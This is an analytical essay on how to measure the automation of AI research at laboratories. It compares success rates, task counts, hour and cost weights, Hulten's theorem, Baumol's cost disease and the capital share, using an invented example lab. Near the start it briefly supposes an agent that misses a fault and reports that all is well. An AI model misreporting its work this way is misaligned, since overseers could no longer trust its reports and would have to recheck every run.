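The success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents working unaided succeeded 79% of the time when asked to monitor a training run, but only 25% of the time when asked to write the code that runs finished models for users. The average of the two rates, 52%, would not describe either kind of work well.

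Converting a success rate into an automation score requires a judgment about how the agent fails. An agent that monitors runs successfully 79% of the time does not necessarily save people 79% of the monitoring. If it always recognizes when it can't handle a run and calls someone, a person only has to deal with the remaining 21%. If it sometimes misses a fault and reports that all is well, a person may have to keep watching every run. The same success rate could therefore correspond to a rating of 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

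Another problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. The increase could therefore be due to better models, to researchers learning which tasks to keep for themselves, or to both.

Suppose 100 tasks of two to four hours come up in a month. Researchers give 50 to agents, which complete 23 unaided. The agents' success rate is 46% on the tasks they were given, but they have completed only 23% of all the tasks.

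| | Tasks that come up | Tasks given to agents | Completed unaided | Success rate | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50 | 23 | 46% | 23% |
| Researchers delegate more boldly | 100 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 32% |
| Researchers delegate only the easiest tasks | 100 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 21% |

When people delegate to AI more boldly, its success rate falls even though it takes over more of the work. A government that used the success rate to measure automation would therefore mistake an increase for a decrease. It would make the opposite mistake when people delegated more cautiously, because the success rate would rise while AI did slightly less of the work.

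The direction of the bias at OpenAI is unclear. The company reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Harder tasks would tend to hold success rates down, so the agents may have improved more than the change in success rates reflects. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

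The bias in the level is easier to predict. People rarely hand over a task that they expect an agent to fail, so agents would probably do worse on all two-to-four-hour tasks than on the ones they were given. A laboratory could test this by giving agents a random sample of its tasks, including those that researchers would rather keep, though this would waste some time and computing power.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore measure different things and cannot be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's figure is a share of research work, and it allows for human supervision. OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, excluding any in which a person intervened.

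### The example lab

An invented laboratory, the example lab, has a list of 20 tasks whose scores are beyond dispute. AI does 18 of them completely, so each of those scores 1. People do the other two, which score 0.

| Part of the work | Tasks on the list | Number | Done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Searching earlier work; proposing hypotheses | 2 | 2 |
| Experiment design | Choosing a model and data; planning comparisons; choosing measures of success | 3 | 3 |
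| Coding | Writing experiment code; preparing datasets; building evaluations; debugging; making code faster; reviewing code; adding it to the main software | 7 | 7 |
| Running | Scheduling runs; launching them; monitoring them; recovering from failures | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | Collecting measurements; checking for chance results; interpreting results | 3 | 2 |
| Research direction | Deciding which questions to pursue, which projects to continue and where to put people and computing power | 1 | 0 |
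| Total | | 20 | 18 |

People at the example lab interpret the results and decide what to do next. No real laboratory had automated the other 18 tasks so thoroughly by late 2026, but these two could plausibly be the ones left to people. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' research judgment. People's lead over agents in coming up with ideas looked less secure. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

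With no other information about the tasks, the obvious method is to count them equally. Each of the 20 then has a weight of 1/20, and the unweighted share is 18/20, or 90%.

Suppose an assessor finds the coding entries too broad. Debugging, for instance, could become four tasks: reproducing the fault, locating it, writing a fix and testing it. Splitting the other entries similarly turns the 7 coding tasks into 27. The list now has 40 tasks, and AI does 38 of them, or 95%.

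A second assessor thinks coding is a single activity and merges its original seven entries into one. AI does 12 of the 14 tasks on this list, or 86%. The example lab has the same staff, agents and computers in all three cases, and the same people decide what it works on.

If the red line were at 95%, the laboratory would be below it on the original list but would reach it on the longer one. Its government could then face a threat of sabotage because someone had lengthened the list.

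### Why hours add up and counts do not

The example lab has 11 automated tasks outside coding and two human tasks. If the list divides coding into $k$ tasks, the unweighted share is

$$S(k) = \frac{11 + k}{13 + k}.$$

Setting $k$ to 1, 7 and 27 gives the three shares above. With 187 coding tasks the share is 99%, and it approaches 100% as the splitting continues. The two human tasks remain, but each makes up a smaller fraction of the total.

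Splitting the human tasks has the opposite effect. If research direction is split into five entries, for example choosing questions, stopping projects, scaling up experiments, assigning people and assigning chips, AI does 18 of 24 tasks and the share falls to 75%. Rival states could each argue for the list that suited them and defend it as more detailed and therefore more accurate.

Existing task lists vary widely in detail. Epoch AI's has just over 60 tasks, whereas Anthropic sorted its sample into 542 categories at several levels, with 378 at the finest level. A longer list may still be more detailed in some areas than in others. Coding leaves plenty of written records, while a conversation in which two managers drop a project may leave none, so a list compiled from records could easily divide coding more finely than decision-making.

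If an assessor kept revising a task list by Epoch AI's rule for when to split a task, the share of tasks done by AI could fall even as AI took over more of the work. The rule gives a reason to divide coding while AI can do only some parts of it. Once AI does all of the coding, that reason is gone, and the assessor could merge the coding entries again. The remaining human tasks would then be the ones worth dividing.

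When tasks are weighted by hours or money, splitting a task doesn't change its total weight. Suppose debugging takes 100 hours a month, and an assessor splits it into finding faults, which takes 70 hours, and fixing them, which takes 30. The two new tasks still take 100 hours together. If every task on the list counts equally, however small it is, the split raises debugging's total weight from 1 to 2.

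The general version is short. Let $q_i$ be the hours that task $i$ takes, or the money spent on it. The share is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i q_i a_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

Splitting task $i$ into parts leaves the hour-weighted share unchanged if every part has the original task's automation score, $a_i$. The parts' hours add up to $q_i$, and together they contribute $q_i a_i$ to the numerator, so both the numerator and the denominator stay the same. An unweighted share uses the same formula with $q_i = 1$ for every task. Splitting a task can change this share because each part gets a weight of 1, so a task split into three parts counts three times instead of once.

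Splitting a task into parts with different scores can leave the total unchanged if the task's original score was an average of the parts' scores, weighted by hours. Suppose debugging takes 100 hours, 70 to find faults and 30 to fix them, and AI does all of the finding and none of the fixing. Debugging as a whole should score 0.7, which gives 70 hours of automated work, the same as when the two parts are scored separately.

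However, all-or-nothing scores bring back some of the problem. If an assessor decides that AI "leads" debugging because it does most of the work, and the cut-off is 4, the whole task scores 1 and contributes 100 hours. After the split, only the 70 hours of fault-finding count. Weighting by hours keeps the task share the same when a task that AI does entirely or not at all is split, but a task that people and AI divide between them also needs a fractional score.

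One advantage of counting tasks equally is that it requires no records of hours or spending, which a company might refuse to show to a foreign government. It is also a reasonable way to follow a trend. If the automated share of a fixed list rises from 60% to 90%, AI has taken over more tasks, even if the 90% itself means little. Epoch AI had this use in mind when it proposed tracking the fraction of automated tasks over time.

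A red line depends on the level, though, which is where the method is weakest. Two governments could agree on a list of tasks and freeze it, but the number of tasks they included for coding and for research direction would determine how much each counted. They would have chosen weights without discussing what the weights should measure.

### The same problem in labour economics

Economists ran into these difficulties when they tried to estimate which jobs language models would affect. The best-known attempt is Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which used the O\*NET database of occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the method, explains that a task counts as "exposed" if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes a worker without lowering quality. People and a language model graded the tasks, and the researchers combined the grades into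 a score for each occupation.

Exposure is a much weaker condition than automation. If a model cuts an eight-hour task to four hours, the task counts as exposed, even though a person still has to do those four hours of work. The same task could score a 2 on Epoch AI's scale. A laboratory could therefore have 100% of its tasks exposed and still need people for every one. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and did not try to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

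The scores also describe what was feasible at the time of grading. The publicly available models Eloundou and colleagues had in mind belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, although what they had seen of GPT-4 strongly influenced them. *AI Exposure Scores* notes that the results became an empirical foundation for the debate about the future of work, long after those models were out of date.

When all tasks count equally, an occupation's exposure score depends on how its work is divided into tasks. O\*NET lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. Suppose that 8 are technical and exposed, and 7 are managerial and not exposed. The occupation's exposure is then 8/15, or 53%. If O\*NET listed all the managerial work as a single task, exposure would be 8/9, or 89%, even though the scientists' work would be the same.

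Eloundou and colleagues also found that occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. AI researchers do both kinds of work, so an unweighted score for them depends heavily on how many of the listed tasks involve each.

Later work scores tasks by evidence that people use AI for them, rather than by whether AI could do them. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had Claude analyse transcripts of people's conversations with it. They found that 49% of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. The conversations were split about evenly between people handing over a task completely and people working on it with the AI.

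Transcripts are better evidence of what people do with AI than a grader's estimate of what they could do. But "a quarter of their tasks" is still a count, so it depends on how a job is divided into tasks. If a job has five listed tasks and people use AI for one of them, it falls short at 20%. If that one task were listed as two, and people used AI for both, the job would qualify with two tasks out of six.

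## Weighting tasks by time

Weighting each task by the hours it takes avoids these arguments over how finely to divide a job. People can log hours, and hours give tasks as different as planning and debugging a common unit. The share of hours automated is also easy to interpret as the share of human work AI has replaced.

Hours are somewhat harder to fake than a task list, because they have to add up to the time staff worked. A laboratory that wanted to look less automated could say that its researchers used to spend half their time on research direction, but it would then have to report correspondingly little time on coding. An inspector could compare that figure with the code they wrote.

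Before automation, people at the example lab, where AI now does 18 of the 20 tasks, divided every 100 hours of work as follows.

| Part of the work | Hours before automation | Hours in tasks that AI now does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 5 | 5 |
| Experiment design | 10 | 10 |
| Coding | 40 | 40 |
| Running | 15 | 15 |
| Analysis | 20 | 10 |
| Research direction | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

People still interpret the results, a task that took 10 of the 20 hours of analysis, and decide what to work on. The task share is therefore 80%. This is lower than the 90% found by counting every task equally, because the two human tasks took 10 hours each, twice the average for the list. If they had taken one hour each, the share would have been 80/82, or 98%.

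### How to collect the hours

The simplest method is a diary in which researchers write down what they worked on. Filling it in during the day repeatedly interrupts their work, but waiting until Friday means some guessing. By then, they are more likely to remember a long afternoon of debugging than a five-minute conversation that changed the plan. Overlapping work is also hard to record in a diary. A researcher who reads a paper during a training run could enter the hour under running experiments, under studying other work, or half under each.

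Software can do the logging instead. Chan and colleagues propose a tool that uses AI to sort whatever is on a researcher's screen into their 11 activities. They call the metric "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking app, and think it is moderately feasible. Someone would have to write the software and deal with employees' objections to being watched, though AI should make the tracking easier over time. A company might also hesitate to share a detailed breakdown because it could reveal the company's priorities and weaknesses to competitors.

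The tool would miss work that happens away from a screen, such as thinking about a problem on the way home. That probably matters more for research direction than for coding. Suppose half of the example lab's 10 hours of direction took place over lunch. The tool would record 95 hours, 80 of them on tasks that AI now does, so the share would be 84% instead of 80%.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report the median and the mean percentage of time that researchers spend on each activity. Only the means could serve as weights, because the medians can all be zero, as they are if one researcher codes all day, another runs experiments all day and a third analyses results all day. But the means give someone who works 20 hours a week as much influence as someone who works 60, so it would be better to divide the total hours spent on each activity by the total hours worked.

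Surveys are cheaper than either method. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers roughly how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task. To answer, researchers have to imagine the same week without AI. They may overestimate the savings while a tool is new and underestimate them once they are used to it, so reported savings could level off while real savings keep growing.

A survey can also ask what people would give up for access to AI agents. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people about such a trade, and that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This does not mean that agents do work that takes up 40% of the team's hours, because the trade was hypothetical and the answer depends on which colleagues the respondent imagines losing.

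None of these methods works for a task that only AI has ever done. Someone has to estimate how long a person would have needed, as OpenAI does when it sorts its agents' tasks into time ranges such as two to four hours. The estimate depends on which person they have in mind. An engineer who wrote the software might need 20 minutes to fix a fault that would take a new colleague two days.

Experts can disagree widely about how much time automating a task would save, even when the task is well specified. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) showed eight researchers an example task for an AI. The AI has to change a language model so that each word draws on only some of the others (sparse attention), then retrain and test it. One researcher said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time, and recalled spending at least a month on variants of the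 method. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

If every estimate is twice the true figure, the share stays the same, because the numerator and the denominator both double. But uneven errors distort the share. If an assessor doubled the hours for the example lab's automated tasks but got the human tasks right, the share would be 160/180, or 89%.

### What researchers spend their time on

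Owen's interviews, published in August 2024, are useful because they describe AI research before agents did much of it. All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. Both remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior and did more planning and management. Six emphasised planning and creating hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this was quick compared with implementing the ideas. Owen concludes that both kinds of work are crucial.

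The interviews were qualitative, so they support the conclusion that implementation takes longer than coming up with ideas, but they don't support specific weights. The example lab's 40 hours of coding and 5 hours of ideation are consistent with that ranking, but 60 hours of coding and 2 hours of ideation would be too.

Owen also asked what would happen if AI could pass tests then under development. These tests covered debugging a supplied program and running well-defined experiments, such as the one on sparse attention. Six of the eight researchers predicted that this would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours, and some of their examples suggested about half. The other two objected that their work involved harder and more open-ended problems. One researcher distinguished faults that produce an error message from those where the program runs normally but gives mathematically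 wrong results. The second kind is much harder to debug, and an AI that could fix it would be far more useful.

Six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level soon. OpenAI's automated research intern, announced two years later, seems able to do much of what the tests covered. If the optimistic estimates of working time were right, such a system could bring the automated share of a laboratory's tasks to about 50% without choosing any research questions.

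One interviewee warned that the effect of automation could vary greatly between instances of the same task, so hours saved might be a poor guide to overall impact. The classification in OpenAI's November 2026 report fits this warning. It lists how researchers allocate their time under "inputs", along with the use of agents and its cost relative to human labour, and lists code changes and experiments under "outputs".

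### Hours before automation and hours now

Automation changes how people spend their time, so an assessor has to decide which period's hours to use. People at the example lab now work 25 hours to produce the same amount of research that once took 100.

| | Hours before automation | Hours now |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 tasks that AI now does | 80 | 5, all spent reviewing AI's work |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 10 |
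| Research direction | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |
| Share of hours in automated tasks | 80% | 20% |

The 80% uses base-period weights, which stay fixed at their values before automation. The 20% uses current weights, which change as the work does. If $h_i^0$ is the number of hours that people spent on task $i$ in the base period and $h_i^t$ is the number they spend on it now, the two shares are

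$$S_{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^0 a_i}{\sum_i h_i^0}, \qquad S_{\text{current}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^t a_i}{\sum_i h_i^t}.$$

Both formulas use the same automation scores, $a_i$, but different weights. Base-period weights give the share of people's original work that AI has taken over, while current weights give the share of people's remaining time that goes to tasks AI carries out. Both figures are correct, but a government that took the 20% as the extent of automation would badly misjudge the laboratory.

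Under current weights, a task also perversely loses weight as AI gets better at it. If the example lab's agents were less reliable and people had to spend 20 hours reviewing their work, automated tasks would account for 20 of 40 hours, or 50%. If the agents became so reliable that nobody reviewed anything, the automated share would fall to zero, even though AI would still do 18 of the 20 tasks. The share would also fall to zero if an assessor listed reviewing as a separate human task.

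If a laboratory's staff spent another 25 hours in meetings about research direction, the share would fall further, from 20% to 10%, because they would spend 5 of their 50 hours on automated tasks.

Current hours are still worth collecting to see what work people are left doing, which Chan and colleagues' time-tracking metric measures. At the example lab, it would show coding falling from 40% of people's time to zero, research direction rising from 10% to 40%, and reviewing AI's work rising from zero to 20%. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from research activities to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation, though they warn that a change in company priorities can also alter how people spend their time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

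Base-period weights are the better choice for a red line, and a year before agents came into wide use, such as 2024, would make sense as the base period. But few laboratories are likely to have kept detailed time records that year, so most would have to reconstruct their hours from memory and old documents. A laboratory founded in 2026 would have no hours from 2024 and would have to use another laboratory's.

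Fixed weights also become less relevant with time. Consumer price indexes have the same problem, because people stop buying some of the goods in the original basket. Statisticians therefore update the basket periodically and join the new series to the old one. That works for inflation, which measures how much prices have changed. But updating the example lab's weights would immediately cut its share from 80% to 20%, and a lab that had crossed a red line at 75% would be back below it.

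One way to avoid this is to weight tasks by the hours people would need to do the lab's present work without AI. Suppose the example lab now does five times as much of each task that AI has taken over, while people do the same amount of interpretation and direction. The automated work would take people 400 hours and the rest would take 20, so the automated share would be 400/420, or about 95%.

This version reflects changes in the amount of work, but the share has risen from 80% to 95% although AI has not taken over any new task. The laboratory would not have paid people to do 400 hours of this work. It runs the extra experiments because agents have made them cheap, and some are probably not very valuable. A phrase such as "weighted by human working time", which is roughly how The Rundown AI describes Anthropic's index, could refer to the hours people spent before automation, the hours they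 spend now or the hours they would need without AI. For the example lab, these give 80%, 20% and 95%.

### Why agent hours are not human hours

One way to avoid these estimates is to count how long agents run, which computers record automatically. OpenAI's much-quoted figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday comes from such a count, with eight hours of runtime treated as a workday. Agents in its research organisation had reached that ratio by mid-August 2026. Until June, their total runtime was below the total hours that people worked.

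This ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they produce, although Fortune described it as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, gives the example of a researcher who works for eight hours while four agents run for a total of about 25 hours. The ratio is about 3.1 whether the agents produce five useful experiments, produce three useful ones and two dead ends, or spend much of the day retrying things that had failed.

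Because agents can run in parallel, their total hours in a day can far exceed what a person could work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Agents can also be faster or slower than people, depending on the task. An agent might take ten minutes to write a program that would take an engineer a day. It might also spend six hours failing at a repair that the engineer could finish in two.

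Adding agent hours to human hours at OpenAI would give an AI share of 3.1/4.1, or 76%. If the company then switched to a model that did the same work in half the time, the ratio of agent to human hours would fall to 1.55 and the AI share to 61%, so the laboratory would look less automated. A model that took twice as long would raise the share.

The sum also counts some work twice. When an engineer spends an hour supervising four agents on one repair, the log shows five hours, though the engineer might have finished the repair alone in three. A task share should count the three hours, which someone still has to estimate. Runtime is still reasonable evidence that OpenAI's researchers came to use agents far more during 2026, and it may help an inspector estimate how much computing power the agents consume.

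### An hour that settles months of work

The main objection to weighting by time is that a short task can determine what happens in all the long ones. Suppose a laboratory holds a one-hour meeting to decide whether to test a new training method on a much larger model. If the test goes ahead, four people will each spend 40 hours a week on it for 12 weeks. That is 1,920 hours of work, so the meeting accounts for about 0.05% of the total. If agents took over everything except the meeting, the task share would be 99.95%, but people would still decide whether to run the test.

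Before the meeting, the people in the room had read earlier results, discussed them with colleagues and perhaps changed their minds. A careful log would include that time as part of the decision. But even with another 40 hours of preparation, the decision would account for only 2% of the total.

The weight is also the same whether the decision is good or bad. If the method is useless at scale, the team has wasted most of the 1,920 hours, which it could have spent on something else. If the method works, the laboratory may use it in every later model.

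Weighting the decision by all the work that follows would instead overstate its importance. Anyone would make some decisions the same way, and a manager who approves an obvious project has not contributed 1,920 hours of work. The importance of a decision depends on what the laboratory would have done otherwise, which working hours do not measure.

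## Weighting tasks by cost

Weighting tasks by time counts an hour of the chief scientist's work the same as an hour of routine debugging by someone who is paid less. If laboratories pay more for work they value more, cost should be a better guide than time to how much a task matters. Labor and computing power can also both be measured in money, which puts them on the same scale.

Suppose that before automation the example lab paid 3 units an hour for research direction, 2 for interpreting results and 1 for everything else.

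| Part of the work | Hours before automation | Pay per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 tasks that AI now does | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Research direction | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 130 |

When tasks are weighted by cost, AI's share is 80/130, or 62%. The same 18 tasks make up 80% of the total when weighted by hours and 90% when every task counts equally.

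Pay is easier to change than hours. If the example lab had doubled its pay for research direction, the share would have been 50%. A rise in the company's valuation could have a similar effect if senior researchers take more of their pay in stock than junior ones do. Fixing the weights before automation would at least stop a lab from giving raises to lower its score.

### Who gets the computing bill

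Wages may be the smaller part of the cost. A lab also pays for the computing power its experiments use and, more recently, for AI agents. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

Suppose that for every 130 the example lab spends on pay, it spends 270 on computing power for experiments. Someone has to decide which task the 270 belongs to.

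| Where the 270 goes | Cost of automated tasks | Total cost | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (pay only) | 80 | 130 | 62% |
| To running experiments, which AI does | 350 | 400 | 88% |
| To research direction, which people do | 80 | 400 | 20% |

An accountant would charge the task that uses the chips. Cluster logs record how much compute each run used, so an inspector could check the figure. But the people who commission the experiments decide how the laboratory spends the 270, not the agents that launch and monitor the runs.

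OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports assigning the cost of computing power to the decision about which experiments to run. When the company restricted work on its Astra model, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and left the total largely unchanged in the workloads it analysed. Experiments therefore used about as much computing power as before, but it went to different experiments, and that choice depends on research direction.

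Neither assignment is satisfactory. Nobody would pay 270 just to have runs launched and watched, and assigning a decision the cost of everything that follows from it overstates the decision's importance, just as it does when tasks are weighted by hours. Splitting the bill evenly gives 54%, but there is little reason to prefer that figure except that it falls between the other two.

### Hulten's theorem

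Economists face a similar problem when they add up productivity gains across industries. If steelmakers become 1% more productive, how much does the whole economy gain? The economist Charles Hulten gave the standard answer in 1978. In an efficient economy with fixed resources, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For small gains in several industries,

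$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\Delta A_i}{A_i}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{sales of industry } i}{\text{GDP}}.$$

Here $Y$ is total output and $A_i$ is the productivity of industry $i$. For a laboratory, $Y$ would be the research it produces on a fixed budget, $A_i$ the productivity of task $i$, and $\lambda_i$ that task's share of spending.

If the 18 tasks in the example lab become 1% more productive before automation, the lab can do the same work for about 0.8 less, counting pay only. That is 0.6% of its budget of 130, and the lab can spend it on more research. In an efficient lab, an extra unit of money buys the same amount of progress in every task, because otherwise the managers would already have moved money to the tasks where it bought more. So it makes almost no difference where the 0.8 goes. The best argument for cost weights is that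 an assessor can therefore work out the effect from the accounts without knowing how the tasks fit together.

Real laboratories may be far from efficient. Managers often ration computing power by quota or queue, and salaries depend on rivals' offers as well as a researcher's contribution. If good decisions about research direction are worth much more to a laboratory than the salaries of the people who make them, cost weights will understate their importance.

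The theorem also doesn't match the formula for a task share. Industries' sales add up to more than GDP, because the same steel counts once when the steelmaker sells it and again in the price of a car. If research direction is like the carmaker, the cost of computing power should likewise count toward both running experiments and commissioning them. But the weights in a task share have to add up to 1, so the assessor must choose which of the two tasks to count that cost under.

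### Why the theorem fails for large changes

The more serious limitation is that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, and full automation is a very large one. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) describes the theorem as a true simplification "only under very restrictive conditions." Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) extends the analysis to large changes. An industry's share of spending moves as its productivity changes, so a weight measured at the start becomes less accurate over time. How far the share moves depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

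To see how large the error can be, suppose first that the example lab's tasks combine in fixed proportions, so every unit of research needs the same amount of coding, interpretation and direction as before. The table compares the research the lab then gets for its money with the forecast from the initial weight of 62%.

| Change in the 18 automated tasks | Forecast from the initial weight | Result with fixed proportions |
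|---|---|---|
| 1% more productive | 0.6% more research | 0.6% more research |
| Cost a fifth as much | 2.7 times as much | 2.0 times as much |
| Cost a hundredth as much | 17 times as much | 2.6 times as much |

The forecast for the second row is $5^{80/130}$, or 2.7. With fixed proportions, the cost of the old amount of research falls from 130 to 66, so the same budget buys 130/66, or 2.0, times as much research. Even if the automated tasks became free, interpretation and direction would still cost 50, so the lab could get at most 130/50, or 2.6, times as much research for its money.

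Fixed proportions mean an elasticity of substitution of zero. The forecast would be exactly right if the elasticity were 1. If it were 2, many cheap experiments could largely replace good judgment. Cutting the cost to a fifth would then yield 3.5 times as much research, more than the forecast. The accounts from before automation are the same in all three cases.

The same problem arises in whole economies. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for these changing weights almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil was a small part of total spending, but industries could not easily do without it. When an input is hard to replace, its share of spending understates the harm from a shortage and overstates the benefit from a sudden abundance, which is what automation brings.

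A cost-weighted share of 62% gives, at most, the effect of a small further improvement, measured from where the laboratory stood before automation. It does not mean that AI is responsible for 62% of the laboratory's progress.

### Baumol's cost disease

After automation, the example lab spends 16 on the 18 tasks that used to cost 80, with 11 going to agents and 5 to the people who review their work. Interpretation and direction still cost 50. If an assessor uses current weights, the automated share of spending is 16/66, or 24%.

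Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories make goods with far less labour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending goes to whatever does not get cheaper.

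The human tasks gained weight in the 24% figure only because everything else became cheaper. Rising wages would increase their weight further. If laboratories competed for the few people with good research judgment until pay for the two human tasks doubled, the automated share would fall to 16/116, or 14%.

According to Baqaee and Farhi, US productivity grew 20 percentage points less in total from 1948 to 2014 because slow-growing bottleneck industries took up a rising share of sales.

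Weights based on current spending are useful to a laboratory choosing what to improve next. By Hulten's theorem, a further 1% productivity gain in the automated tasks would add only about 0.24% to the example lab's research, while a 1% gain in interpretation and direction would add 0.76%. But a red line based on current spending has the same flaw as one based on current hours, because the score falls as agents get cheaper.

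One compromise is to average the old and new weights, as statisticians do in some productivity indexes. The average of 62% and 24% is 43%, and $5^{0.43}$ is 2.0, the correct gain with fixed proportions. But the method works only after the change has happened, when the new weight is known. It is also inaccurate for very large changes. If the automated tasks cost a hundredth as much, it gives a gain of 4.3 times instead of 2.6.

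The automated share of spending doesn't have to fall. If the example lab responded to cheaper agents by doing five times as much of the automated work, that work would cost 80 again and its share would return to 62%. Whether the share rises or falls depends on whether a laboratory's use of agents grows faster than their cost falls.

### What OpenAI spends on agents

At OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. The median reached $2,400 a day in October, according to OpenAI's November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

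The median roughly quadrupled in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI applies the term "researcher" to everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The November report also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. At $2,400 a day, agent use comes to roughly $600,000 over 250 working days. If an employee costs the company $1 million a year, that is 60 cents of agent use for every dollar of labour, up from 15 cents at August's $600 a day.

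The median also fails to reflect much of the total cost. Suppose nine researchers use $600 a day each and a tenth uses $7,000. The median is $600, but the average is $1,240, and the tenth researcher accounts for more than half of the total.

The Rundown AI points out that API prices do not show what OpenAI pays to run its agents. If the true cost were a third of the list price, the 60 cents would be 20 cents. List prices still have some merit as a measure, because when a company is short of chips, it cannot sell the computing power its own researchers use, and the lost revenue is a real cost.

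High spending can also result from a company's incentives. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber encouraged its staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The company spent its annual AI budget in four months and then had to cap spending. If an assessor had weighted tasks by AI spending, the caps would have looked like a decline in automation.

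### Why tokens measure verbosity as well as work

Companies usually charge for models by the token, so an agent's bill depends on how much text it reads and writes. Suppose two agents fix the same bug, but one writes 20,000 tokens and the other writes 200,000 because it reasons at length and tries several patches that fail. At the same price per token, the second agent's output costs ten times as much, though the laboratory ends up with the same working program.

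In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. It is hard to believe researchers got 50 times as much done. Some of the growth is extra work, and some is agents writing more text for each piece of work, but the token count does not separate the two.

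OpenAI's sorting of agent tokens by Epoch AI's categories has the same weakness. If the figures for January to August 2026 were used as cost weights, high-level planning would get almost no weight because it makes up a minimal fraction of the output. The figures also leave out the tokens that agents read. An agent that reviewed a month of experiment reports and recommended one project might read millions of tokens and write a single page.

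A more basic problem with using tokens as weights is that people don't produce any. At the example lab, agents produce no tokens for interpretation or direction, so both tasks would have a weight of zero and the task share would be 100%. To compare AI's work with people's, an assessor also has to include wages.

### The capital share

Chan and colleagues propose a measure that includes wages and needs no task list. The capital share of AI research spending is

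$$\frac{\text{computing costs for AI research}}{\text{total spending on AI research, including labour}} \times 100.$$

The reasoning is that as AI takes over people's work, money should move from salaries to computing power. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly feasible. Companies already track this spending for their budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research would help make their figures comparable. Spending figures also reveal less about a company's methods than a record of who did what, so a government might obtain them more easily.

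They acknowledge that the capital share can rise for other reasons, including larger training runs, changes in the price of computing power, and waste. The example lab's 270 of computing power for experiments shows how much these other causes matter.

| Situation | Computing power | Pay | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 270 | 130 | 68% |
| After AI takes over the 18 tasks | 281 | 55 | 84% |
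| No automation, but twice the spending on experiments | 540 | 130 | 81% |
| After automation, with computing power at half the price | 140.5 | 55 | 72% |

A laboratory that merely doubles its spending on experiments looks almost as automated as one that has given 18 of its 20 tasks to AI. If computing power became cheaper while AI took over those tasks, a rival would see a rise of only four percentage points.

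Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of how a company uses its computing power. Automation should increase the part used to run models for the company's own staff. This would distinguish the second and third rows of the table, since agents use 11 of the 281 in one case and nothing in the other. But 11 is only 4% of the example lab's computing budget, even though AI does nearly every task on the list. A government would have no obvious way to tell what percentage should worry it. Companies would also resist sharing the breakdown, which Chan and colleagues class as highly sensitive because it shows competitors a company's resources and productivity.

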